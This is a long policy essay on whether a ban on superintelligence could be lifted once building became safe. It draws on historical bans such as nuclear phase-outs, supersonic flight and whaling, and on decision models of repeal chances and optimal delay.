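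Taiwan's legislature repealed a ban on nuclear power, but the government phased out the reactors anyway. A clause in the Electricity Act required every reactor to stop by 2025. In a November 2018 referendum, 59% of voters supported abolishing the clause, and legislators removed it the following May. But the government's new energy strategy kept the same target (World Nuclear Association, *Nuclear Power in Taiwan*). Operators took the last reactor offline on 17 May 2025, according to *Taiwan's Nuclear Phase-out* (Chao, Wei and Yang, 2026), which was written for a group that supports the policy. An estimate of the chance that governments will lift a ban in practice should therefore count this one as kept.

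### Bans that took decades to end

Belgium's law of 31 January 2003 banned new nuclear plants and limited existing ones to forty years of operation (Climate Change Laws of the World, *Act on nuclear energy for industrial electricity production*). Parliament amended it in 2013 and 2015 to keep an old reactor running. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the government negotiated another ten years of operation for the two newest reactors, and on 15 May 2025 the lower house voted 102 to 8, with 31 abstentions, to repeal the law (World Nuclear News, *Belgium reverses phase-out policy as Denmark reconsiders nuclear*).

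By then much of the industry had shut down. Two Belgian reactors had closed in 2022 and 2023, and others closed in 2025, the year of the repeal. About two-thirds of the nuclear capacity that shut down worldwide that year was Belgian, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). At the end of April 2026 the prime minister announced that the state meant to buy the country's reactors, as ThePrint's *Belgium to retain its nuclear plants, reversing 2025 phase-out plans* (2026) reported. The ban could be reversed, but doing so in 2015 would have cost far less than in 2025.

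Switzerland may also lift its ban on new reactors. Its parliament voted to do so on 18 June 2026, and Euronews (2026) reported that the energy minister, Albert Rösti, defended the change as a way to keep the nuclear option open. Supporters of banning superintelligence use the same argument to justify imposing a ban. According to *Nuclear Power Referendum* (2026), a briefing by the political party Volt Switzerland, opponents of the Swiss change had until 8 October to collect the 50,000 signatures needed to force a referendum, which would take place on 28 February 2027 at the earliest.

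Italy gave up nuclear power after a referendum in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl disaster. Silvio Berlusconi's government later tried to bring it back, but the accident at Fukushima in Japan delayed that effort by about fifteen years. In June 2011, three months after the accident, about 94% of those voting in another referendum rejected the government's plan. The lower house has now voted 155 to 86 to pass a new bill to restore nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Italian bill on nuclear energy progressing through parliament*.

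The American ban on supersonic flight is the best test of a ban with an obvious condition for ending it. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) forbade civil aircraft to exceed the speed of sound over the United States without special permission. As the FAA recounts in *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), it objected to sonic booms, not speed, but researchers could not yet identify a level of boom that people would accept. The agency thought aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground, and it offered permits for special flights partly so that manufacturers could prove this.

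The ban on supersonic flight has lasted 53 years, even though regulators had named the danger, described what would remove it and left a way to gather the evidence. The FAA proposed noise limits for supersonic aircraft in 1990 but withdrew them in 1994 because it wanted more research. In 2018 Congress told it to take the lead on standards. President Trump ordered the ban's repeal in June 2025, and a year later the FAA proposed letting operators fly supersonically if they show that the pressure of any boom at ground level is no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on supersonic flight, *H.R. 3410* (2026), in March 2026. Public comments on the FAA's proposal closed on 17 August 2026, according to the international law firm DLA Piper (2026). The president's deadline for final noise standards is June 2027.

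The ban probably delayed its own repeal, because manufacturers had little reason to develop a quiet supersonic airliner that airlines could not fly over land. A ban on superintelligence could likewise slow the development of safety methods if it left nobody with a reason to fund them.

### Germany's three months

On 14 March 2011, days after the accident at Fukushima, the German chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium, and the country's seven oldest reactors went offline. On 30 June the Bundestag voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The last three shut down in April 2023, slightly late because of the gas shortage after the invasion of Ukraine. Swissinfo has reported that a new government might reconsider.

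Barnett uses this as his example of a temporary ban that became permanent, and the dates support him. But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 that banned new plants and limited how long existing ones could run. Merkel's coalition had extended those limits only in the autumn of 2010, against strong opposition, and the moratorium suspended that extension. So the three-month moratorium returned Germany to a policy that many voters had wanted for a decade. A pause on AI would be more likely to become permanent in the same way where a large movement already wanted development to stop for good.

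### Bans that still stand

The whaling ban is the most worrying precedent for anyone who relies on scientists to end a ban. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season, and promised to assess whale stocks and consider new limits by 1990. Its scientists devised a cautious method for calculating safe catches, but in 1993 the chairman of the scientific committee, Philip Hammond, resigned because the commission kept ignoring the committee's unanimous advice. The commission accepted the method in 1994 but has never used it to allow commercial whaling.

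By then many members opposed all whaling, however many whales there were, and lifting the ban takes three-quarters of the votes. In 2018 a Japanese proposal to resume commercial whaling lost by 41 votes to 27. Japan left the commission the next year and started hunting again in its own waters. Norway had resumed in 1993 under a formal objection to the ban. Whaling states could therefore resume hunting without a repeal. If a ban on superintelligence became as hard to lift, some governments might leave it too, and one departure could cause a catastrophe.

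The Antarctic mining ban is harder to escape. Governments spent most of the 1980s negotiating rules under which companies could mine there, but France and Australia refused to sign in 1989, and in 1991 the treaty states agreed on a prohibition instead. It took effect in January 1998. From 2048, any state with a vote may call a conference to review the ban, which people often wrongly say expires that year. A change agreed there would need ratification by all 26 states that had a vote in 1991, and binding rules for mining would have to be in force first. If an agreed change has not taken effect within three years, a state may withdraw. Nobody knows whether the ban would survive strong demand, because mining in Antarctica has never looked profitable.

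The treaties on cloning and heritable genome editing bind only the European states that have ratified them, though many other countries have similar laws. In the United States, Congress instead added a clause to the annual budget in December 2015 that stops regulators from considering any trial involving embryos with heritable changes. The clause lapses unless Congress renews it, and Congress did so throughout the following decade. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out of a draft, but the full committee restored it within weeks, months after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Finke proposes an AI agreement that expires by default, in the hope that expiry dates keep bans from becoming permanent. This case suggests that they do so only when somebody is willing to defend letting the ban lapse.

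### What seems to predict repeal

Bans ended soonest when a small group could lift them and its members wanted to. Berg's colleagues and the American health department each lifted their bans in about the time it took to write new safety rules. Belgium needed only a parliamentary majority to lift its ban, but getting one took 22 years and a war. Lifting the whaling and Antarctic bans requires agreement among many states with opposed interests. Having new rules ready to replace a ban also seems to help, though the whaling commission had such rules for decades and did not lift its ban.

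Whether a ban is lifted also depends on the reason for it. A fear of accidents can fade as evidence comes in, but someone who thinks cloning a person or killing a whale is wrong will not change their mind just because the method has become safe. For now, public opposition to superintelligence seems to depend on safety and control. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But attitudes to whaling also once depended largely on the number of whales, and they hardened during the ban.

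On these criteria, superintelligence is a mixed case. Demand for repeal would be strong because companies, patients and armed forces would all have something to gain. Under the MIRI draft treaty, only the United States and China would have to agree at first, far fewer governments than for Antarctica, but either could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety.

The thirteen cases are not enough to estimate how often bans are lifted. Four of the bans ended, if Taiwan counts. Even if the thirteen were a random sample of all technology bans, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of repeal would run from about 9% to 61%. The sample isn't random, because people remember bans that caused controversy. The list probably leaves out many short moratoriums that ended quietly, and others that stopped a technology so early that nobody now misses it.

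The cases are also not independent. The same war and the same climate targets drove the recent reversals on nuclear power, so Belgium, Switzerland, Italy and Denmark are closer to one observation than four. The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International lists South Korea and Sweden as having changed course, and reports that arguably only one country still actively pursues a phase-out. PBS's *More countries are turning to nuclear power* reports that Spain still plans to close its seven reactors between 2027 and 2035. Someone making the same list in 2015 would have concluded that nuclear bans last.

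Bans that still stand may also end later, and the oldest on the list has lasted only 63 years. The cases therefore provide some evidence about whether bans last a few decades, but almost none about whether a ban could last for centuries.

### Skills that disappear

Lifting a ban restores permission to build something, but not necessarily the ability. In May 2025, the Danish parliament voted to study nuclear power, forty years after ruling it out. The energy minister, Lars Aagaard, listed questions about safety, waste and emergencies and said, "We don't have that knowledge, but we need it." Italy's bill also provides for training people in skills the country has let lapse.

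In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented" if designing and testing stopped for long enough, and that a state wanting them again would have to do something closer to reinventing them than to following a recipe. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers and found that much of the work depended on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pick up by practice and cannot fully write down. Designers used computer models and test results, but learned how far to trust them over years of working beside experienced colleagues. Consistent with this, the Soviet Union took about four years to build a bomb, longer than the Americans had, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs had given it a detailed description of the American design.

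When American engineers began to refurbish an old warhead around 2000, they found that they could no longer make Fogbank, one of its materials. The factory had closed, few records remained and most of the staff had left. Recovering the process took years and tens of millions of dollars.

Recovering lost knowledge is still much easier than discovering it the first time. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and within three years they produced a credible design. A paper design leaves out most of the hands-on skill that MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind, but the result suggests that decades without practice would delay a determined state more than stop it.

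Superintelligence differs from warheads because much of AI development consists of code, data and published methods, which remain available after engineers retire. But keeping a very large training run from failing also takes engineers' know-how, and a forty-year ban would outlast nearly all their careers. AI systems left in service could probably teach some of those skills to new engineers. Lost know-how is therefore unlikely to make a ban irreversible, and it would make cheating harder while the ban lasted. But safety skills would fade too, and developers returning after the ban might relearn how to build AI systems before they relearned how to check them.

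### Computing power that builds up

Nuclear testing shows what can happen when a pause ends suddenly. Barnett writes that the 1963 treaty made the 1958 moratorium on tests law, but the moratorium had collapsed in between. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, after months of preparation, and within two months had set off the largest bomb in history. The United States resumed two weeks after the Soviets, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out more tests than in any other year.

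A long ban on AI could end with the sudden jump that Barnett fears. During a pause, unused computing power and methods build up, which people in the field call an overhang. Without a ban, developers gradually increase the size of their training runs and learn something about each new level of ability before moving to the next. If a ban ends all at once, the first training run afterward can skip many levels.

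The size of the jump depends mostly on whether research into better algorithms continues. At the historical rate, cheaper chips alone would give a developer about 16 times as much computing for the same money after ten years. Barnett cites an estimate that in computer vision the computing needed for a given result halved about every nine months. At that pace, better algorithms would multiply the gain by about another 10,000 over ten years, for a total of about 165,000. If a ban slowed progress in algorithms to a tenth of that pace, the total would be about 40. The estimate comes from one branch of AI and is very uncertain, but the two totals are so far apart that the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were far off.

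By the same figures, the ban would weaken while it was in force. A project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $25 million after ten years in the slow case. A medium-sized company could afford that, but the project would still be hard to hide. In the fast case it would cost about $6,000. Raising the price of hardware would help only for a while. Barnett calculates that a decade of ordinary progress might cancel a tenfold increase.

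A ban would itself slow some of this, because companies that could not train larger systems would buy fewer chips and chipmakers would have less money for research. Governments could also lift the limit in steps, as Finke suggests. If they let training runs double in size every six months and tested the results each time, developers would use up a 40-fold build-up in less than three years and a 165,000-fold one in almost nine. During those years, anybody willing to cheat could skip the remaining steps and train the largest system the build-up allowed.

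## How the comparison changes when a ban can be repealed

In the worked example of option value, a superintelligence that goes well is worth V = 100, a world that never builds one is worth S = 20, a catastrophe is worth 0, and p is the chance that building ends in catastrophe. The example assumed that people would build superintelligence if they found out it was safe. But governments have kept some other bans long after the original reason for them had weakened, so repeal can't be taken for granted. The example therefore needs a repeal chance r, the probability that governments lift the ban once building has become safe.

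### The break-even chance of repeal

People under a ban start with a world worth S. In a share 1 − p of cases they learn that building is safe, and in a share r of those cases governments lift the ban and the world gains the difference between V and S. This gives two values to compare:

value of a ban = S + (1 − p) × r × (V − S)

value of building now = (1 − p) × V

The ban is the better choice when r is higher than

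r* = [(1 − p)V − S] / [(1 − p)(V − S)]

If p is 0.2, r* is 60/64, or about 0.94, so someone who puts the danger at 20% should support a ban only if they are at least 94% confident that governments would lift it when they should. If p is 0.5, r* falls to 30/40, or 0.75.

The bar is this high because an unnecessary ban loses far more points than a catastrophe. Banning gains an average of only 4 points over building now, the option value found earlier, but the world loses 80 points if building is safe and the ban stays. A 6% chance of that loss is enough to cancel the gain.

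When p is above 0.8, building now is worth less than the 20 points a permanent ban is worth, so a ban is better even if nobody ever lifts it. The option to repeal the ban adds value but doesn't affect the choice. It decides the choice only when building now is better than never building, because the case for a ban then depends entirely on what people will do later.

The same formula shows how dangerous building must be for a ban to win at each repeal chance.

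| Repeal chance (r) | Danger above which a ban wins, if S = 20 | Danger above which a ban wins, if S = 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 11% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 6% |
| 0.9 | 29% | 2% |

Someone who sets S at 80 would prefer a ban at a danger of 12% even if the chance of repeal were only 50%. Bostrom's life-expectancy figures imply an S of just under 3, and someone using that value would prefer a ban at a danger of 20% only if the chance of repeal were above 99%.

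Nobody knows what r would be for superintelligence. Four of the thirteen technology bans compared earlier ended, if Taiwan's counts, which is a rate of about 0.31. If r were the same and S were 20, a ban would be the better choice only if the danger were above 73%. But that rate is a poor guide to r, because r covers only what governments do once the danger has passed, and some of those bans may have lasted for good reasons.

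Two refinements move the break-even point, r*, in opposite directions. If 5% of V is lost to the delay, r* at p = 0.5 rises from 0.75 to 0.80. If researchers use the time to make half of the dangerous cases safe, r* falls from 0.75 to 0.50 at p = 0.5 and from 0.94 to 0.83 at p = 0.2. Supporters of a ban who doubt that governments will lift it promptly therefore have a strong reason to protect safety research during the ban.

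### Lifting the ban too soon

Governments can also make the opposite mistake. Let e be the chance that they lift the ban while building is still unsafe. Someone then builds a fatal superintelligence and the world loses S, so the average loss is p × e × S:

value of a ban = S + (1 − p) × r × (V − S) − p × e × S

If governments lifted the ban regardless of the evidence, r and e would both be 1, and the formula would reduce to (1 − p)V, the value of building now. Such a ban would only delay the gamble, unless researchers made superintelligence safer in the meantime.

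Rules that make repeal easier will usually raise both the chance that governments lift a ban when building is safe and the chance that they lift it when building is unsafe. In an invented example with S again 20, these chances are 95% and 50% under easy rules, and 70% and 5% under strict rules.

| Danger (p) | Build now | Ban, easy repeal | Ban, strict repeal | Ban nobody lifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
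| 20% | 80 | 79 | 65 | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | 53 | 47.5 | 20 |
| 80% | 20 | 27 | 30 | 20 |

With S at 20 and a danger of 50%, easy repeal is the best choice, even though governments would wrongly lift an unsafe ban half the time. Easy repeal protects people less than strict rules do, but it is more likely to deliver the benefits, which carry more weight at this value of S. Strict rules become the better choice when the danger passes about 69%. If S is 80, a fatal mistake is four times as bad as an unnecessary ban, and strict rules are better at any danger above about 12%.

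Governments' ability to tell the two situations apart would depend partly on the tests available. Bostrom models a series of safety tests in which a system's chance of failing equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10% chance of killing everyone would pass each test nine times in ten. These tests can identify very dangerous systems, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10% danger from a 20% one. In this model, the best plan is for developers to launch early if the system keeps passing and keep working on it if it keeps failing, with no fixed launch date. Bostrom adds that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results.

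Rival governments might want to repeal a ban and still be unable to. Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, describes the problem in an essay on restraining AI development. Within one country, a company can show its safety evidence to a regulator that doesn't compete with it, as aircraft makers do. An international body would need staff whom both the United States and China trusted, and the evidence might include the most sensitive details of how a system works. A leak could speed up any secret project in the other country. Each government might therefore refuse to submit its evidence, and the ban would stay in force even if a safe design existed.

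Carlsmith suggests partial remedies, such as AI-assisted verification or more neutral evaluators, but is not sure that any would work. Governments could also share their methods openly, though the leading country would lose its advantage. If an agreement leaves this question for later, the chance of repeal could easily start out low without anyone intending it.

### Chances that add up

A small yearly chance of ending a ban becomes a large one over time. If a ban has a 1% chance of ending each year, the chance that it ends within a century is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. At 2% a year, it is 87%. To keep the chance below 10% over a century, the yearly chance would have to stay near 0.1%.

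The possibility of repeal should partly reassure people who fear a permanent ban and worry those who want one. A ban can end through deliberate repeal, but also through war, a change of government or a secret project. Carlsmith doubts that governments could hold back AI for several decades, because many actors could develop it, parties to an agreement might withdraw, and it is hard to verify what researchers in other countries are doing. The treaty banning biological weapons had no effective inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing it.

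Better algorithms would make cheating easier. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance has halved roughly every eight months. If leading developers stopped and that pace continued elsewhere, a rogue project with a tenth of their computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects progress to slow during a pause, especially if researchers have less computing power for experiments, and thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of enforcing the pause for at least a few years.

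A ban that ends by accident can still do some good if safety research has continued. Suppose building superintelligence today would carry a 50% risk, the risk falls by a tenth each year, and the ban has a 10% chance of collapsing each year. The risk when the ban ends would average about 25% across the possible collapse dates. If the yearly chance of collapse were 1%, the average would be about 4%. These figures don't account for the computing power that would build up during the ban.

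The pace of safety research matters more than almost anything else in these calculations. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially compared with the present race but might not be enough. If research cut the risk by a tenth each year, a 50% risk would fall to about 30% after five years, or to under 2% if research halved it each year.

### How long people now alive should wait

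Bostrom's comparison of building at once with never building left out temporary bans. A second model in the same paper covers them by calculating which launch date gives people now alive the most remaining years of life on average. It keeps the earlier life expectancies of 40 years before a successful launch and 1,400 years after it, which correspond to yearly death rates of 2.5% and about 0.07%. The danger of launching starts at p₀ and falls by a constant percentage each year.

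If m₀ and m₁ are the death rates before and after launch, and k is the rate at which the danger falls, the average remaining life after a delay of t years is

E(t) = (1 − e<sup>−m₀t</sup>)/m₀ + e<sup>−m₀t</sup> × (1 − p₀e<sup>−kt</sup>)/m₁

The first part counts the years people live while they wait. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well and by 1,400 years. The delay that makes the total largest is

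t* = (1/k) × ln[p₀(m₀ + k)/(m₀ − m₁)]

and if this comes out negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

Bostrom tabulates the best time to launch superintelligence for different starting levels of danger and different rates at which research reduces it. If the danger falls by 10% a year, the best choice in his model is to launch at once when it starts at 5%, wait about eight months when it starts at 20%, and wait about nine years when it starts at 50%. If the danger halves each year, the best wait is about two and a half years when it starts at 20% and about four years when it starts at 50%. When research achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is usually to launch immediately, because people die during the wait and safety barely improves.

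Under the formula, people should stop waiting when the danger falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k), whatever it was at the start. This threshold is about 19% if the danger falls by 10% a year and about 3% if it falls by 50% a year. Faster research justifies a stricter standard because each further year of waiting reduces the danger more.

In the model, if the danger starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, launching at once gives people 700 years of life on average, and launching after nine years gives about 910. A 20-year ban would still be better than launching at once, at about 813 years. The advantage disappears after roughly 28 years, so on this view a ban could be too long without being close to permanent.

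If the nine-year ban became permanent, people would live another 40 years on average. Given that possibility, the ban would be worth having only if the chance of ending it on time were above about 76%. With a starting danger of 20%, the best delay adds less than a year to average life expectancy, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a permanent ban would cancel the benefit.

Several changes to the assumptions lengthen the best delay. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay for the 50% case rises from about nine years to eleven. When the danger falls by only 1% a year, the same discounting changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years. Medicine that slowed ageing without superintelligence would also lengthen the best delay, because fewer people would die while they waited. Bostrom, replying to critics on LessWrong, named longevity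 medicine as a good way to make longer delays worthwhile. But if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, the best delay gets shorter.

Bostrom also argues that the timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Researchers could learn much more once they had the actual system to study, so a pause of a few months just before deployment might reduce the danger more than years of waiting beforehand. Bostrom therefore advises moving quickly towards highly capable AI and then being ready to pause. A ban on development would stop the work before that stage, but governments that lifted the ban in steps could still pause at the last step. His advice depends on developers being able to hold such a system safely while they study it, which Christiano doubts.

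### Carlsmith's yearly test

Carlsmith asks whether another year of waiting would reduce the danger from AI by more than the risk that year would add. People could ask this again every year instead of searching for a best date. On Carlsmith's figures, about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so a year of waiting exposes a person now alive to a 0.75% chance of death. It also exposes humanity to the background risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, which Carlsmith puts at 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year reduces the danger from AI by more than a threshold between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

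Suppose the danger is 20% and a year's work reduces it by a tenth. That cut of 2 percentage points easily justifies waiting. Once the danger has fallen to 5%, a year's work removes half a point, which is too little to justify the deaths of people now living but five times what is needed to justify the risk to humanity. At 1%, the cut is 0.1 points, and there is no longer a case for waiting on either count.

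Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, the constant rate that would give people 40 more years on average. Carlsmith thinks this is too high by enough to matter and uses 0.75%, the share of people who die in a year now. Over a ten-year delay, Bostrom's rate implies that about 22% of people now alive would die, and Carlsmith's implies about 7%. Carlsmith's figure is much nearer the truth, because most people alive today are young. For delays of many decades his rate becomes too low, since at a constant 0.75% people would live another 133 years on average.

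The choice of rate greatly changes the answer. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) gives the equivalent rule for humanity's survival, which is that the best time to launch is when the yearly relative gain in the chance of success equals the background risk of extinction. The table applies both formulas to a danger that falls by 10% a year.

| Whose survival counts | Yearly background risk | Stop waiting when danger falls to | Best delay if danger starts at 20% | Best delay if danger starts at 50% |
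|---|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive, Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| People now alive, Carlsmith's death rate | 0.75% | 6% | 11 years | 20 years |
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | 1% | 29 years | 38 years |

Most of the disagreement about how long a ban should last could therefore come from whose survival people count, even if they agree about AI. Bostrom has said on LessWrong that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people. Carlsmith gives a lot of weight to future generations and concludes that an ideally managed pause should last at least a few years and perhaps quite a bit longer. The background risk could also change during the pause, for instance if weaker AI systems helped people make biological weapons or defend against them.

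The yearly test also counts against demanding near-certainty before lifting a ban. Carlsmith warns that some advocates ask for a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus, and forget that the world runs other risks while it waits. If the danger fell by 10% a year, reducing it from 1% to 0.1% would take about 22 years. The background risk over those years would add up to about 2.2%, so humanity would accept a 2.2% risk to reduce the danger by 0.9 percentage points.

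Defenders of strict standards can reply that nobody will be able to measure the danger that precisely. If experts estimate it at 1% when it is really 10%, a rule that seems too strict may be about right. This is a good reason to set a stricter limit than the formula gives, but it doesn't justify a standard that no system could ever meet, because r would then be zero.

### Writing an end into the ban

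A ban's drafters can influence r and e by setting the default, meaning what happens if nobody can agree. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues for "explicitly temporary commitments". *How to Make the Future Better*, a Forethought essay in that series, suggests that major new laws and institutions should end after a set period, such as 20 years, unless legislators reauthorise them. Thomas Jefferson made a similar argument in a letter to James Madison, writing that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living.

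MacAskill's main example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments created it under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Other countries were more willing to join an American-led project because its first terms were temporary. A temporary ban on superintelligence might attract reluctant governments for the same reason.

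MacAskill thinks temporary terms suit decisions that people don't yet have the wisdom to make well, such as which rights to give AI systems and how to use resources in space. That reasoning favors a temporary ban on superintelligence for people who want a ban because too little is known about safety, but not for people who are already sure superintelligence should never be built.

The ban in the MIRI draft treaty continues after each scheduled review unless the parties agree to change it, whereas a ban with a reauthorisation clause lapses unless its supporters win a vote to renew it. A reauthorisation clause therefore raises both r and e, because supporters can no longer keep the ban by blocking a decision.

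The clause's value depends on whether legislators vote according to the evidence. Suppose they vote every 20 years, and renew the ban 95% of the time if building is unsafe but only 30% of the time if it is safe. After two votes, r is 0.91 and e is about 0.10. With p at 0.5 and S at 20, and ignoring losses from delay, the ban is worth about 55 points, compared with 50 for building now. If legislators instead renewed the ban 80% of the time whether or not building was safe, r and e would both be 0.36 and the ban would be worth only about 31.

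Twenty years may also be the wrong interval. If building became safe in the third year, people would wait another 17 for the next vote. Shorter terms would reduce that wait but give governments more chances to let the ban lapse while building was still unsafe. MacAskill suggests that a law's term could be measured in something other than calendar time, such as the amount of computing that has taken place. A ban could similarly schedule its votes by progress in safety research, so that they came closer to when there was something new to decide.

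However a ban is drafted, it cannot guarantee both safety and a firm end date while the pace of safety research is unknown. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows this for plans to slow down a leading AI company. Its model has a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline that limits how late any new level of ability may arrive. The model's numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. In this scenario, safety research has to reduce the danger of the final system by a factor of about 57. That takes at least 17 of the 30 months available, even if the company gives all its computing power to the task. The company can meet both the ceiling and the deadline only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

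A ban that expires on a fixed date resembles Gan's deadline, and a ban that ends only on proof of safety resembles the ceiling. If research is slow, the first kind will expire while building is still dangerous, and the second will last longer than planned. Governments could use the first years to learn how productive the research is, then choose the length of the next term accordingly.

A regulator could also set a limit that changes as evidence comes in. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a regulator and a company that can expand a new technology but never shrink it. The technology is either good or bad. Both sides learn about it by using it and by letting time pass, and the company may know more than the regulator and care less about the harm. The paper proves that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale that the regulator adjusts as it learns,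 gives the best worst-case guarantee. It also proves that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace with a better one.

This second result means that if a ban were a limit that rose with the evidence, later governments would have no reason to repeal it, so regulators would not have to bind their successors. But the proof assumes that the later regulator has the same aims as the first. It does not cover a new government that cares more about winning a war or less about future generations. The model also assumes that the regulator can still enforce the cap after the technology turns out to be bad, which might not be possible with superintelligence.

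Carlsmith favours a similar arrangement, in which the restraint applies again at each new level of AI ability and developers must meet a standard to go further. This spreads the risk of a mistake over several smaller decisions, rather than a single decision to lift the ban. Carlsmith also mentions expiry clauses as a way to stop the enforcing institutions from entrenching themselves. Drafters could give inspection and surveillance powers a shorter term than the ban, so that governments could renew the ban without automatically renewing those powers.

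### What the case for a permanent ban would need

A permanent ban is worth S, so a repealable ban is the better of the two whenever the gains from justified repeals outweigh the losses from mistaken ones:

(1 − p) × r × (V − S) > p × e × S

With S at 20 and p at 0.8, the two sides are equal when r equals e. A danger of 80% is also the point at which a permanent ban becomes as good as building now. So wherever a permanent ban is better than building, a repealable one is better still unless later governments are poor at judging when to lift it. For a repealable ban to be better than a permanent one at a danger of 90%, later governments would have to be more than 2.25 times as likely to lift it when building is safe as when it is unsafe. At 99%, they would have to be about 25 times as likely.

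One way to defend a permanent ban is to hold, as Yampolskiy and Stop AI do, that building superintelligence will always be too dangerous. This claim has to cover the future as well as the present, because the danger could be 90% today and 5% in fifty years. Carlsmith thinks that never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake and, more importantly, that it won't be an option, because any real ban will be too leaky to last forever.

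Binder's model gives a further argument against waiting forever. If the yearly background risk never falls below some minimum above zero, humanity will eventually die out without superintelligence, so a launch with any chance of success is better than never launching. But in the model, only reaching a secure future has value, and the years before that have none. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would last another thousand years on average. Someone who values those years could reasonably refuse to risk them on a launch that was almost certain to fail. People might also find other ways to reduce the background risk.

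Distrust of later decision-makers is a different reason, and it doesn't require the danger to be permanent. Binder points out that governments and companies worry more about their own survival than about humanity's. Suppose the danger from AI were falling by 10% a year, and a government threatened by nuclear war saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction. Under the same rule, it would launch when the danger reached about 9%, though waiting until about 1% would be best for humanity. Progress in safety could make things worse if it reduced the danger enough to tempt such a government but not enough to make launching wise for everyone else.

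However, distrust of later governments rarely justifies a permanent ban by itself. At a danger of 50%, with S at 20, a repealable ban is worth more than a permanent one even if later governments are three times as likely to lift it wrongly as rightly. Someone who sets S at 80 would want them to be at least four times as likely to lift it rightly as wrongly, which is a demanding standard for governments under pressure from rivals. The case for a permanent ban is strongest for people who think life without superintelligence would be nearly as good as life with it. They would lose little from a permanent ban, but they also have the least need for the argument that a ban keeps the choice open.

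## Why leaving the choice to later generations might matter

The calculations so far count only results. The world gains points if later governments lift the ban at the right moment and loses points if they don't. Many people who want to leave the decision about superintelligence to later generations would still want that if both choices scored the same. They have three different reasons, which are easy to confuse.

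One reason to leave the choice to later generations is that they will probably understand AI better than we do, and so will probably decide better. This is option value again, and it is worth only as much as the improvement in the decision.

Another possible reason is that later generations have a right to decide. They will have to live with the result, so on this view we owe them a say even if they would choose no better than we would.

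The last reason is doubt about values. People today may be wrong about what makes a future good, and safety tests can't correct that mistake. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe, then take its time to work out what future to aim for, avoiding irreversible steps until it was reasonably confident. Ending ageing shows why someone might want this, because people could agree on all the medical facts and still disagree about whether it would be good. Bostrom counts it as the main benefit of superintelligence for people now alive, while the philosopher Hans Jonas doubted that it would be a blessing, because a world in which nobody dies has little room for children.

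The three reasons can point to different decisions. If researchers proved that a design was safe, better knowledge would no longer be a reason to wait, but Jonas's doubt would remain. If civilisation declined and people in 2150 knew less than we do, that would not reduce whatever right they have to decide.

### Decisions that a later majority can undo

The right to decide has a history in democratic theory. In 1984, while West Germans were fighting over nuclear power stations and missiles, the political scientists Bernd Guggenberger and Claus Offe edited a book of essays on the limits of majority rule. Vobruba's *The Limits of Legitimation* (2006) draws on that book to explain why people who lose a vote accept the result. They accept it more readily if they expect that the decision can be reversed, since they may be in the majority next time. They have less reason to accept a decision the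 more final it looks.

Vobruba describes what people will tolerate. Andrae (2017), in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, treats the same point as a condition of legitimacy. Majority rule can claim to hold over time only if those who lose a vote today could change the law once they become the majority.

Andrae then distinguishes a law from its consequences, both of which a later majority might want to undo. A parliament can repeal a law that allowed nuclear power, but the country will still have to look after the waste for thousands of years. Offe, whom Andrae quotes, wrote that the waste shapes the living conditions of future generations like a fact of nature. If a later majority can change the law but not its consequences, its right to decide is only formal.

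The difference between repealing a law and undoing its effects favours a ban over building. A government that permits superintelligence can repeal the permission, but the repeal will do nothing if the system has taken control. If a government bans superintelligence, a later majority can change both the law and most of its effects, except the deaths that superintelligence might have prevented in the meantime.

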